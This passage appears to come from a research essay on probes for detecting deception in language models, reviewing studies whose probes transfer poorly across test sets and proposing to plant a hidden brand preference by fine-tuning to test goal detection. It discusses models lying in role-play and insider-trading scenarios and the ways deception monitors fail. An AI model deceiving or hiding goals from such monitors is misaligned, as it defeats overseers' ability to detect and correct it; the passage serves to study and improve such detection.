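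Bajwa and Poesio's probes did well on AI Liar and much worse on the role-playing set. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this gap to what makes an example deceptive in each set. In AI Liar, as in their training data, the honest and deceptive versions contain the same answer, and only the system prompt makes it a lie. In the role-playing set, both versions share the same scenario, and the assistant's answer determines whether the example is deceptive.

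That pattern suggests that the probes mainly detected a kind of prompt. In the training data, the two versions differ only in whether they describe the assistant as honest or deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio left out the prompt's own tokens so that the probe couldn't read the label there. But a trace of the word "deceptive" could still be present in the assistant's statement, just as a trace of "salesperson" could help the salesperson probe. The high score on AI Liar is some evidence against such a simple shortcut, because its prompts describe situations. Even there, though, a probe could score well by recognising prompts that invite a lie.

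They attribute the gap between their 0.706 and the 0.964 reported by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to a difference in model size. That is plausible, since larger models seem to represent truth more consistently, but nobody ran the same procedure on models of both sizes.

Their steering experiments support the same conclusion. They added the probes' directions to the activations while the model judged whether the assistant in a transcript was being deceptive. On the role-playing set, the most effective direction moved the model's judgement of honest transcripts about a third of the way towards its judgement of deceptive ones. When the model wrote its own replies under steering, their average deceptiveness, which a judge scored from 1 to 10, changed by at most 1.4 points on either test set. Each average covered 24 replies. A direction that controlled an aim to deceive should have had a larger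 effect on the replies, so these directions seem to affect how the model recognises deception in a text more than whether it deceives.

Yoo and Skapars examined what fails to transfer. They described the activations by their 100 principal components, the directions along which activations vary most in the training data. Probes trained on each test set within these components scored from 0.869 to 0.950, so the components contained the information needed to identify deception. The probe trained on role-playing relied on other directions. When the researchers used labelled examples from each test set to select 8 to 15 of the components, but still trained the probe only on role-playing, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on the "report" version of insider trading and to 0.832 on the poor answers.

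The researchers had a language model describe the texts that activated each component most and least, to find out what the components represent. The components that the original probe relied on appeared to track surface features of the role-playing scenarios, while those that transferred seemed to capture a more abstract contrast. Choosing components by these descriptions, with no labels from the test sets, raised the "report" score to 0.881 but the score for poor answers only to 0.662. The researchers didn't test whether changing the components changes the probed model's behavior, so a component that transfers could still represent what deceptive texts have in common rather than a goal.

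Even an ideal deception probe would leave most of the question about goals open. Hollinsworth and colleagues say explicitly that they detect statements the model believes are false, not an intent to deceive or true statements that mislead. A salesperson might tell a lie to sell an ionizer, and a doctor might tell the same lie to calm a patient. A probe that detected both lies would not show what either speaker wanted, let alone what the model wanted.

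### Planting a goal in the vacuum-cleaner model

Planted goals suggest a better experiment than the original salesperson probe. Researchers could fine-tune 40 copies of the vacuum-cleaner model. Half would learn to favour a brand called Norvo in every role, and the other half would learn a change of similar size with no preferred outcome, such as using the word "Norvo" more often without recommending it. The label would describe the copy of the model rather than the prompt. Every copy would play the salesperson, the adviser and a reviewer with no role, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the role.

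The researchers would train the probe on 30 copies and test it on the other ten, in situations where favouring Norvo requires different behaviour. The model would have to praise the brand to one customer but say nothing more to another who already wants it. They would record the activations before any brand comes up, so that the probe couldn't just detect a recommendation the model was about to make. If the probe still worked, they could copy the state it found into an ordinary model and see whether that model began to favour Norvo in all three roles, including in response to objections that the training never covered.

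Success would show that a probe can find a goal that researchers have planted in a model and can already describe. Whether the same probe would find a goal that arose on its own during training depends on whether the two kinds of goal are represented similarly. To test this, researchers would need a model with an unplanted goal that they had already identified by another method.
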